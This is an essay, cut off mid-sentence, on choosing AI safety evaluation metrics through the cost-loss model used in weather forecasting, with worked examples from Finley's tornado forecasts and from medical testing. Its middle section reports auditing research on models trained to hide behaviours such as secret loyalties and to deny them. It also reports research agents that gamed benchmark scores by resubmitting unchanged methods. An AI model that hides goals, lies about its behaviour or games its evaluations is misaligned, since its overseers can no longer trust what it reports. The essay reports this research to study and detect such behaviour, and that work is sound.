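# Choosing AI safety evaluation metrics by the release decisions they inform

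## Release decisions and the cost-loss model from weather forecasting

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run safety evaluations on AI systems to find out how those systems might cause harm. In a typical evaluation, testers give the system many requests or tasks and count how often it does something it should not. They usually summarize the count as a single number, which informs the release decision, that is, whether to deploy the system, deploy it with restrictions or safeguards, or hold it back.

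In a hypothetical test, a new model refused 997 of 1,000 requests for help with serious crimes and complied with the other three. The manager who decides on release could look at the 0.3% failure rate. She could look at the worst of the three answers and ask how much damage a criminal could do with it. Or she could ask the testers to estimate the probability that releasing the model will lead to serious harm, which they did not measure directly. These measures can lead to different decisions, so the manager needs to know which one to use.

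Weather forecasters have argued over a version of this question since the 1880s. They also produce numbers that other people act on, and they have long used a simple model, the cost-loss model, to work out what a forecast is worth to someone deciding whether to pay for protection. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with the model's premise, a remark by the American meteorologist Allan Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." They gain value when they change what somebody decides. Applying the model to AI safety evaluation is so far more a proposal than an established practice. Weather forecasting has real counts to work with, so it is the better place to learn the model.

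### The table and the rule

*Predictability and economic value*, a paper by Richardson from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the standard form of the cost-loss model. A user of forecasts faces a possible adverse event, such as ice on a road. Before knowing whether the event will happen, the user can take a protective action, meaning any step that prevents or limits the harm. This action costs C whether or not the event happens. A user who doesn't act loses L if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

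| | Harmful event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

Protecting against an event costs C whether or not the event happens. Not protecting costs L if the event happens, which has probability p, and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss (the probability-weighted average cost) is pL. Protection is the cheaper choice when pL > C, or equivalently when p > C/L. C/L is the user's cost-loss ratio. If gritting a road costs 1,000 euros and leaving it icy costs 8,000 euros in accidents, the ratio is 0.125, and the road authority should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight.

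That ratio for gritting comes from Richardson, who collects estimates from several trades: 0.125 for winter road gritting, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load. These ratios are all far below one half, so a sensible user will often pay for protection against something that probably won't happen, and most of those payments will turn out to be unnecessary.

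Under this rule, the forecaster supplies p and the user supplies C and L. A forecaster who gives only a yes or no takes over part of the user's job. Carter (1972) points out in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* that such a forecaster normally announces the more likely outcome, and so treats every user as if C/L were 0.5. At that ratio a miss and a false alarm do equal damage, so accuracy is a special case of the model.

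A user with no forecast can still apply the rule if they know the base rate, which is how often the event occurs overall. They should always protect if the base rate is above C/L and never protect if it is below. A forecast has value only if using it leads to a lower expected expense than the better of these two fixed policies.

In *The Finley Affair*, a history of early forecast verification, Murphy (1996) found the idea behind the cost-loss model in an 1890 article by Nichols, who argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction, because the importance of the event matters as well as its likelihood. Richardson dates the model itself to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*,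 gives the main credit to J. C. Thompson, who published the cost-loss problem in 1950, but adds that Ångström and Bilham had both derived a similar structure in 1922 for forecasts without probabilities. Also in 1950, Gringorten derived an equivalent model while arguing that forecasters and decision-makers should keep to their separate roles. Thompson and Glenn Brier formally derived the rule in 1955. In 1966 Murphy connected the model to the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which is one where forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they actually believe.

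### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard worked example comes from 1884. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps spent that spring forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. From March to May, generally twice a day, he stated for each district whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy pools the results into one table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
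|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley had 28 hits, 23 misses and 72 false alarms. Someone relying on his forecasts would not have protected against the 23 missed tornadoes and would have protected unnecessarily 72 times. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of 2,803 cases, a base rate of 1.8%.

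Finley published the percentage of his forecasts that were correct, which over the whole period comes to 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored higher. It would have been correct on 98.2% of the 2,803 occasions, despite missing the 28 tornadoes that Finley correctly forecast.

Gilbert proposed other measures, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle did the same within a few months. The same forecasts received very different scores on these measures. Finley scored 0.228 and 0.216 on Gilbert's two measures, 0.142 on Doolittle's, and 0.523 on Peirce's. Peirce's measure is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51) minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he gave a false alarm (72 of 2,752). Modern textbooks add more measures, and the Centre for Australian Weather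 and Climate Research (CAWCR) uses the same table to teach nine scores, including the proportion of tornado forecasts that were false alarms (72%).

All of these figures are arithmetically correct, but they can't show whether a farmer in Kansas should have acted on Finley's forecasts because they leave out the farmer's costs. Peirce seems to have noticed this omission. His paper ends with an expression for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of the value of weather forecasts.

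The cost-loss model compares policies by their total cost. Here, each of Finley's 2,803 forecasts counts as a separate occasion for the same decision. A farmer who follows the forecasts protects 100 times, at a cost of C each time, and loses L in each of the 23 missed tornadoes, for a total of 100C + 23L. A farmer who never protects loses 51L, and one who always protects pays 2,803C. If protection costs a twentieth of the loss (a cost-loss ratio of 0.05), following Finley costs 5L + 23L = 28L, never protecting costs 51L, and always protecting costs about 140L. At this ratio, Finley's forecasts cut the cost almost in half compared with never protecting, the best fixed policy, even though never protecting has the higher accuracy.

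Finley's forecasts help only some users. They beat never protecting when 100C + 23L is less than 51L, which means C/L is below 0.28. They beat always protecting when 100C + 23L is less than 2,803C, which means C/L is above 23/2,703, or about 0.0085. Outside that range, one of the fixed policies is cheaper.

The two limits are the probabilities of a tornado after each of Finley's forecasts. A tornado occurred on 28 of the 100 occasions when he forecast one, or 28%, and on 23 of the 2,703 occasions when he forecast none, or 0.85%. A user whose ratio is above 0.28 should not protect even when Finley forecasts a tornado, because a 28% probability is too low to justify it. A user whose ratio is below 0.0085 should protect even when he forecasts none, because a 0.85% probability is high enough. The two forecasts lead to different actions only for users whose ratios are between these limits.

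The table below gives the total expense at several ratios, in multiples of L. The last two columns concern perfect foresight, which Richardson uses for comparison.

| C/L | Follow Finley | Never protect | Always protect | Perfect foresight | Relative economic value of Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23.1 | 51 | 2.8 | 0.05 | −7.4 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 51 | 28 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 51 | 140 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
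| 0.25 | 48 | 51 | 701 | 12.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 51 | 1,402 | 25.5 | −0.86 |

The top row, where the loss is a thousand times the cost of protection, matters most for severe harms. Always protecting costs 2.8L over the whole season, while following Finley's forecasts costs 23.1L. The 23 misses account for 23L of that, and the 100 protective actions add only 0.1L. When the loss is this large relative to the cost of protection, following a forecast with many misses is far worse than ignoring it and always protecting, while Finley's accuracy is 96.6% in every row.

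According to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a short history by the US National Weather Service, General William B. Hazen ended the Signal Corps' tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed that a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. In the model's terms, he thought C, the cost of alarming people, was so high compared with the loss an alarm could prevent that no forecast then possible would justify one. He may well have been wrong, but he was at least arguing about the quantities that the decision depended on.

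### Relative economic value

Expense in multiples of L is awkward to compare across users and events. Richardson converts it into a measure called relative economic value, usually written V:

V = (expense of the best fixed policy − expense using the forecasts) / (expense of the best fixed policy − expense with perfect foresight)

The best fixed policy is the cheaper of always and never protecting. Someone with perfect foresight would protect only on the 51 occasions when a tornado was coming, at a cost of 51C. When C/L is 0.05, the expense is 51L under the best fixed policy (never protecting), 28L with Finley's forecasts and 2.55L with perfect foresight. V is therefore (51 − 28)/(51 − 2.55), or about 0.47, which means that using the forecasts brings about 47% of the saving that perfect foresight would bring. A value of 1 means that the forecasts are as good as perfect, 0 means that they are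 no more useful than knowing the base rate, and a negative value means that the user would do better to ignore them.

V is always highest for the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Richardson shows that this maximum equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (false alarms as a share of all occasions without the event), which is Peirce's measure from 1884. The score of 0.523 on Peirce's measure therefore gives the forecasts' value for decisions, but only for a user with a ratio of 0.018. For a user with a ratio of 0.25, the same forecasts have a V of 0.08.

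Modern forecasts follow the same pattern. Richardson plots V for ECMWF's single best-guess forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than a millimetre of rain. Users with a C/L near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value. ECMWF also runs an ensemble, which is many runs of the same weather model from slightly different starting conditions, and uses the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. Each user can then act when that probability reaches their own C/L, and a much wider range of users benefits. Richardson warns that an arbitrary threshold can lose much of this benefit, and that nobody can choose a suitable threshold for a user without knowing that user's C/L.

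V is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how much money is at stake. To convert it to money, a user multiplies V by the amount perfect forecasts would save. In an example from Palmer and Richardson, if perfect forecasts would save the European economy 100 billion euros, forecasts with an overall value of 0.2 would save 20 billion. Even with perfect forecasts, users would still have to pay for protection. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, surveyed American farms and firms and estimated that adequate warnings could avert $5.3 billion a year in weather losses. He estimated that better forecasts and better use of them could save $739 million of that, about 14%.

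### Where the simple table is too simple

The basic model assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. Richardson relaxes this assumption by letting each of the four cells have its own cost. The rule still holds, but the threshold becomes the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting can prevent. If protection prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises from C/L to C/(eL). For example, if a measure prevents half the loss, the probability at which it becomes worth taking doubles. The L in C/L is therefore best read as the loss that protection prevents, which may be less than the whole loss.

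The model also needs a number for L, and some losses are hard to price. Palmer and Richardson use the example of a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a city ahead of a possible hurricane. They count human suffering as part of L, and accept that it must then have a numerical value, at least in principle. Richardson suggests replacing money with utilities, numbers that express how much a person prefers one outcome to another. The user names the best and worst outcomes, then compares an intermediate outcome for certain with a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the user is indifferent determine the utility of the intermediate outcome.

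Utilities can also account for caution. A user who minds a large loss more than its average cost would suggest will protect at probabilities below C/L, and Richardson thinks most users are probably like this. Carter and Thompson study a business with little capital that could not survive a run of bad luck. The policy with the lowest long-run cost is of little use to such a business, because the business may fail first. In Carter's analysis, it protects at a probability somewhat below C/L, with a margin that depends on how uncertain the forecast probability is. The problem is more severe for harm that can happen only once and cannot be undone. Long-run averages then give little support for the rule, and the case for it rests on expected utility.

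Finally, in the simple table a false alarm costs only C. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, recast the fable as a cost-loss problem. The villagers incur a cost C each time they run out to the flock, and a loss L if they stay at home when there is a wolf. After two or three false alarms they stay at home, and the wolf gets the sheep. The false alarms did more harm than the wasted trips because they led the villagers to ignore a real warning. Richardson's results hold only if the consequences do not change over time, and in the fable they do. Managers may likewise start to ignore an evaluator whose warnings repeatedly come to nothing.

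### Carrying the model over to AI

A release decision fits the table fairly well. The protective action might be a delay, restricted access, added safeguards or human review of the system's work. C is the cost of that action, including the benefits users go without in the meantime, and L is the harm it would prevent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a delay for further safety work would cost $20 million and prevent a harm worth $1 billion. C/L is then 0.02, so the manager should delay if she thinks the probability of that harm is above 2%. The three failures in 1,000 requests are evidence about that probability, but not an estimate of it.

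Release decisions usually offer more than two options. In the general method Wilks sets out, the decision-maker lists the available actions and possible events, assigns an outcome to every pair, and chooses the action with the best probability-weighted outcome. Suppose the manager can also release the system with restrictions that cost $5 million and prevent 80% of the harm. Full release then has an expected loss of p × $1,000 million, restricted release costs $5 million plus p × $200 million, and holding the system back costs $20 million. Full release is cheapest when p is below about 0.6%, restricted release is cheapest between 0.6% and 7.5%, and holding back is cheapest above 7.5%. The manager only needs to know which of these three ranges p falls in, so an evaluation that cannot distinguish between them will not help her, however many test cases it contains.

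Developers also make much smaller decisions, far more often. Once a system is in use, a monitoring program can score each response for how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator can block the response or send it to a human reviewer when the score passes a threshold. Here C is a few minutes of a reviewer's time, or the annoyance of a user with an innocent question, and L is the harm one bad response can do. This is close to Finley's situation, because there are thousands of cases, reviewers can check a sample of them, and the operator can fill in all four cells of the table. Richardson's warning about arbitrary thresholds applies directly to the operator's choice of threshold.

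Flagging a response and releasing a system require different numbers, but the two decisions are linked. If the monitor catches 80% of harmful responses, and the ones it misses are no worse than the ones it catches, then as a safeguard it prevents 80% of the harm, so e is 80% in the release calculation. If the missed responses include the most dangerous ones, e may be much lower than the hit rate.

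| | Tornado forecasting | Flagging one response | Releasing a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | A tornado in the district | A harmful response | Serious harm that follows from release |
| Protective action | Taking shelter, securing property | Blocking, human review | Delay, restricted access, added safeguards |
| Miss | A tornado after a forecast of none | A harmful response that reaches the user | Serious harm after release without protection |
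| False alarm | A tornado forecast and no tornado | A harmless response that the operator blocks | Delay or restriction of a system that would have done no harm |
| Base rate | 51 in 2,803 | Share of all responses that are harmful | Share of comparable releases that lead to serious harm |
| Known outcomes | 2,803 in three months | As many as reviewers can check | Very few |

A metric in AI safety may measure the system's behaviour or the quality of somebody's judgement that the system is safe. In the weather example, the 1.8% base rate measures how often tornadoes occurred, while the 23 misses and 72 false alarms measure Finley's errors in forecasting them. The 0.3% failure rate is a measure of the AI system's behaviour. If an evaluator concludes from the test results that release carries a 2% chance of serious harm, that 2% is a forecast, and over many such forecasts one could check how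 often the evaluator was right, as Finley's critics did with his. A system's behaviour doesn't determine how well its developer judges it, so a developer can have an accurate idea of how bad a badly behaved system is.

Forecasting failures from a system's behaviour requires further information, including the scale of use. Suppose a system fails severely once in every billion requests on average, and the failures are independent. The probability of at least one severe failure is about 0.1% in a pilot with one million requests and about 9.5% in a wide release with 100 million. If the cost-loss ratio is 0.02 in both cases, only the wide release needs protection, even though the system and its failure rate are the same.

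The analogy is weakest in the supply of known outcomes. Weather services learn every day whether yesterday's forecasts were right. Wilks cites a tally of about 12,000 American rain forecasts from half of 1980, each with a stated probability and a known result. With that many cases, forecasters can check their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should have rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Users who see good calibration can put the forecast probability directly into the cost-loss rule.

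The check has little power when there are few outcomes. Wilks reviews a 1966 calculation by the meteorologist Edward Epstein, who gave the then-new rain probabilities only as much weight as a record of ten past cases. With that weight, a forecast of 50% had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Ten more forecasts of 50%, five of them followed by rain, would have reduced it only to about 11 points, so a true frequency of 35% or 65% would still have been quite plausible. Rare harms are even harder to check. The chance that ten releases all pass without serious harm is 82% if each carries a 2% risk, and still 60% if each carries a 5% risk. Ten releases without serious harm are therefore barely evidence for one risk over the other, yet a developer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.03 should make opposite decisions at 2% and 5%.

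A single success can still be very influential. On March 25, 1948, two Air Force weathermen forecast a tornado at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, where another tornado had destroyed 117 aircraft five days earlier, and a tornado struck that evening. The National Weather Service credits this forecast with advancing the country's commitment to tornado warnings. Four years later, a new civilian unit issued its first tornado forecast, for parts of Texas, Arkansas and Louisiana. Tornadoes struck north central Texas but neither of the other two states. One correct forecast is compatible with almost any level of skill, and so is one trouble-free release.

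False alarms are harder to count for release decisions than for weather forecasts. Taking shelter does not affect whether a tornado comes, so a weather service can check its warnings afterwards. When a developer holds a system back, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Added safeguards create a similar problem, because a year without incidents may mean that the safeguards worked or that there was nothing for them to stop. Weather records can also be incomplete. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations but thought them too few to cover the territory, so some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Operators who flag single responses can check for false alarms more easily, since a reviewer can read a blocked response afterwards and judge whether it was harmful.

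## The case for average error

Accuracy and the 0.3% failure rate in the opening example are both average-error metrics. They average mistakes over the test cases without weighting them by their consequences. Finley's forecasts show that such a number may be of little use to a farmer whose losses far exceed the cost of protection. Researchers still use averages, and they have good reasons.

### Precision

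An evaluation uses a sample of the requests a system might face, so another sample would give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to measure this uncertainty. If a system passes a share s of n independent pass-or-fail questions, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). An interval of two standard errors on either side of the measured score contains the true score about 95% of the time. If a system passes half of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Every question contributes to this precision, and evaluators don't have to know in advance which questions matter most.

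A score that uses only the worst cases discards most of the sample. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored eleven language models on 901 prompts and reported the mean of the worst 5% alongside the overall mean. The worst 5% is about 45 prompts, and averaging 45 scores instead of 901 makes the standard error about 4.5 times as large, even if the worst scores vary no more than the rest. Some models with similar worst-5% scores were statistically indistinguishable on that measure.

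Testers can gain further precision by giving two systems the same questions and subtracting the scores question by question, which removes much of the difficulty that the systems share. By the formula that Miller gives, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores cuts the variance of the difference by half. The number of questions needed is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²

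where δ is the gap to detect and ω² is the variance of the differences between the two systems' scores. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of reporting a gap that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. With ω² at 1/9 and a gap of three points, n comes to 969, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions.

In practice the precision is often worse, because many tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 after allowing for this grouping and 0.44 without it. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such corrections, re-analyses a public comparison of language models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models are not statistically significant.

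Rare failures require larger samples. A thousand questions are enough to detect a gap of three percentage points, but in safety testing the whole failure rate may be 0.3%. Three failures in 1,000 requests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Testers would have to send about 7,800 requests to each model, if they used separate samples, to tell a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.6% with the same error risks as in Miller's calculation.

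### Comparison without agreed costs

Averages are also easy to compare. If two laboratories each publish a score and its standard error, an outsider can test whether the difference is real, even if the laboratories used different random subsets of the same test. An old score stays usable as long as the test is hard enough to separate new systems. If scores weighted errors by their consequences, two laboratories would have to agree on the weights before anyone could compare their results, and they would have to recalculate old scores whenever they revised the weights.

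A developer and its critics may be unable to agree on how much harm a misused model might do, and their estimates can easily differ by a factor of a hundred. If an evaluator builds one side's estimate of L into the score, the other side has no reason to accept the result. Both sides can accept that the model complied with three requests in 1,000, and each can then apply its own estimate of L. The cost-loss model divides the work in the same way. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a failure, which is also a value judgement, but a much smaller one than deciding how bad a catastrophe would be.

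### A number to improve

Researchers also want a number they can use to judge whether their work is succeeding. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks of the AI developer Anthropic argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, badly lacks one. People who design model architectures can tell whether a week's work helped by checking whether it lowered a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, but alignment researchers usually have no such measure. As a result, he argued, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches deserve more investment, and the field depends on the opinions of a few senior people who disagree with one another.

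Marks proposed a measure for alignment auditing, the part of the field in which investigators examine a model for hidden goals or bad behaviour. Researchers train a model to have a secret flaw, then send an AI agent to find it, with and without a new tool. The tool is useful if it raises the agent's success rate. Like accuracy, this rate is an average that counts every audit once, whatever the flaw. Marks claimed that it had "the right shape" for a measure of progress, but he attached many caveats. At the time, there was only one good test model for open-ended audits, researchers had planted its flaw deliberately, and the tests would have to change as AI systems did.

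Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected strongly in the comments. Ngo argued that the greatest scientific advances replace existing concepts, so nobody can say beforehand which number should rise, and that physicists would have lost most of the progress that followed Galileo if they had picked a number to maximize. Ngo also thought that uncertainty about what to work on is appropriate in a field this confusing, and wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does rather than optimize somebody else's proxy. On this view, a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

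Marks agreed with Ngo about bad metrics, but replied that he was recommending one particular measure, which he had reached after long work on auditing, and that a critic should explain what was wrong with it. He also rejected the opposition between measurement and insight, because people who claim an insight can demonstrate it by solving a problem that nobody else can solve, as atomic physicists did in 1945. He thought Ngo was really arguing against setting concrete problems in advance, whether or not they came with numbers.

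Marks seems right that the dispute has to be about the particular measure, and other commenters did address that measure. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the most dangerous cases, partly because current systems are bad at concealing their aims. Another commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* would hesitate to call a new model aligned on the basis of a passed audit, even if that audit had found the planted flaw every time. This is a serious objection to releasing a model based on the success rate, but it matters less when a researcher is only choosing which of two tools to develop further. Fabien Roger expected any given method to succeed almost always or almost never on a particular test model, so he cared little about a rise from 50% to 60%.

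Marks and his colleagues have since built a larger version of the test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds and to deny them when asked. They gave an auditing agent 13 sets of tools and ran it 16 times on every model with each set. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. Surprisingly, tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to help the agent.

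The detailed results partly bear out Roger's expectation. In one group of models, a tool that reads a model's internal workings raised the agent's success rate at finding a hidden hostility to AI regulation from 0% to 88%, although it was not among the best tools overall. The agent easily found flattery through conversation alone but often missed secret loyalties. Most people would worry more about a model with a secret loyalty than about one that flatters, but both count equally toward the 37%.

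There is now good evidence that researchers can make progress by trying to improve average scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each problem, the agents tried to improve a combined score on three to five benchmarks. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

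Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks into one score with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not offset a failure on one test with a large gain on another. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of general ability. These precautions mattered because gains from optimizing a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

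In an earlier experiment, Anthropic asked its agents to raise a single number. A weak model supervised a stronger model's training, and the number was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential that this training closed. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting.

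These results answer Ngo for problems that researchers know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or very rare failures may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimize. Anthropic adds that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody tested.

### Leaving costs out of training

A further argument for averages comes from economics, though it is easy to overstate. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that classify images when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build this ratio into training by penalizing the system 99 times as heavily on pneumonia cases. The paper compares this practice with ignoring the ratio during training and applying it only afterwards.

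Both methods use the same basic penalty, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct answer. Weighted training multiplies the penalty by a weight w for the true class. The alternative trains with equal weights to get a probability q for each class, and then converts it by the formula

adjusted probability of class y = w_y q_y / (sum of w × q over all classes)

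If pneumonia has a weight of 99 and the only other class has a weight of 1, a 5% probability of pneumonia becomes 4.95/(4.95 + 0.95), or 84%, so the system reports pneumonia. It does so whenever the original probability is above 1%, which is the cost-loss rule with C/L at 0.01.

The first application was diagnosing chest X-rays with deep neural networks. Autor and colleagues gave extra weight to four conditions in turn, and in a fifth variant weighted each condition by its rarity. The second was recognizing small photographs from the CIFAR collections with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. There they gave extra weight to the hardest class, which was cats in one collection and maple trees in the other. They judged every version by two measures that included the weights: weighted loss, the weighted penalty on new images (lower is better), and classification utility,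 the value of the final classifications (higher is better). They trained each version five times, and the table gives the averages.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs afterwards | Utility, costs in training | Utility, costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
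| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| X-ray conditions by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the costs after training gave a lower weighted loss than applying them during training in all seven comparisons, by between 1.4% and 27%. In every case except infiltration, the worst run with costs applied afterwards beat the best run with costs in training. The final classifications improved less, because a better probability often leads to the same classification. Utility rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

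Surprisingly, a system can do worse on a measure after training on it. Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two tasks: learning how likely each class is and choosing what to report. Heavy weights reward the right choice of report but give less reward for learning the probabilities. Suppose a system learns to divide a group of patients who each have a 40% chance of pneumonia into two equal groups, with chances of 20% and 60%. With equal weights, its best predictions move from 40% to 20% and 60%, and its average loss falls by 0.086. With weights in the ratio 99 to 1 and the same total, its best predictions move only from 98.5% to 96% and 99%, and its average loss falls by less than 0.005. Training adjusts a system in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, so training with heavy weights does little to teach it that distinction. The effect reverses at extreme probabilities, so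 weighted training might still be best on some very easy tasks.

There is also a purely statistical explanation, which is that an unweighted estimate is more precise than a weighted one when all observations are equally noisy. Autor and colleagues object that unweighted training should then do better even without the later adjustment, but in their tests the unadjusted predictions did significantly worse than weighted training. This objection seems weak, since even perfectly estimated probabilities would need adjusting to do well on a weighted measure. The practical advice is the same under either explanation.

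The advice is to keep costs out of training and use them when choosing an action. An operator who monitors an AI system's responses would train the monitor to estimate the probability of harm, then set the threshold from C/L. The study does not support ignoring costs when deciding. Predictions that ignored costs throughout performed worst of the three methods, and Autor and colleagues judged all three by cost-weighted measures. The study also does not favour accuracy as a training target, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule and rewards honest probabilities. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the theory does not cover systems that act over many steps.

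### Accuracy assumes equal costs

The main objection to accuracy is that it does commit its users to a cost ratio. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove this using the cost-loss model. They measure decision loss as the extra expense compared with perfect foresight. If L is 1 and c stands for C/L, a false alarm wastes c. A miss costs 1, but perfect foresight would have paid c for protection in that case, so the extra expense is 1 − c. The average decision loss is therefore

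R = c × (share of cases that are false alarms) + (1 − c) × (share of cases that are misses)

When c is 1/2, both kinds of error have a weight of 1/2, and R is half the total share of errors. Accuracy is 1 minus that total share, so

accuracy = 1 − 2R, at C/L = 1/2

Ranking systems by accuracy is thus the same as ranking them by decision loss for a user who finds a miss and a false alarm equally bad. At a C/L of 0.02, a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues give the example of screening for prostate cancer, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Anyone who chooses a screening test by its accuracy is counting unnecessary treatment with erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

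Flores and colleagues also surveyed which metrics researchers use, drawing on 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. They used a language model to record the metrics for binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. They then repeated the analysis with a stronger model on the papers with such classifiers, and checked a handful themselves. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL. At CHIL, 78.8% reported AUC-ROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

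AUC-ROC does not assume equal costs, but for a well-calibrated classifier, it averages decision loss over a set of cost ratios that come from the classifier's own scores. The weight given to a missed cancer therefore depends, in effect, on the classifier being evaluated. Flores and colleagues would rather have experts name a plausible range of ratios, and they propose a clipped version of the Brier score for use with that range. Their survey covers machine learning research in general, so it can't show how often people release AI systems because of their accuracy, and reporting accuracy in a paper does little harm if nobody bases a decision on it.

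When somebody does have to decide, separate counts of misses and false alarms are more useful than their sum. Suppose two monitors each check the same 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. Monitor A misses 10 harmful responses and blocks 100 harmless ones. Monitor B misses 40 and blocks 20. B is more accurate, at 99.4% against 98.9%. At a C/L of 0.02, however, A's errors add up to a loss of 11.8L and B's to 39.6L. An evaluator can still publish both counts without choosing a value of C/L for anyone, and any operator can work out from them that A is the better monitor whenever C/L is below about 0.27.

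## The case for scoring at the decision's own costs

An evaluator who knows the operator's cost-loss ratio can calculate how much each monitor is worth to that operator, as well as publishing two counts. The argument for doing so is that nobody can act on a test result without judging how bad each kind of error is. Whoever sets the threshold has already made that judgment, even if they never wrote it down, so the evaluator may as well ask for it and score the test accordingly. Medical researchers have had a measure for this since 2006, and it applies to AI with little change.

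### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced the measure in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They objected that researchers typically judged diagnostic tests by accuracy measures that ignored the consequences for patients, while full decision analysis could be cumbersome and often required extra data. Their measure, net benefit, needs only the study's own results and a threshold probability t, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would intervene. For n patients,

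net benefit = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor, the odds at the threshold, sets how much a false alarm counts relative to a hit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The threshold is 10% and the odds are 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

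In their hypothetical study, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer. A test detects 40% of those cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men it produces 40 hits and 90 false alarms, and its net benefit at a 10% threshold is

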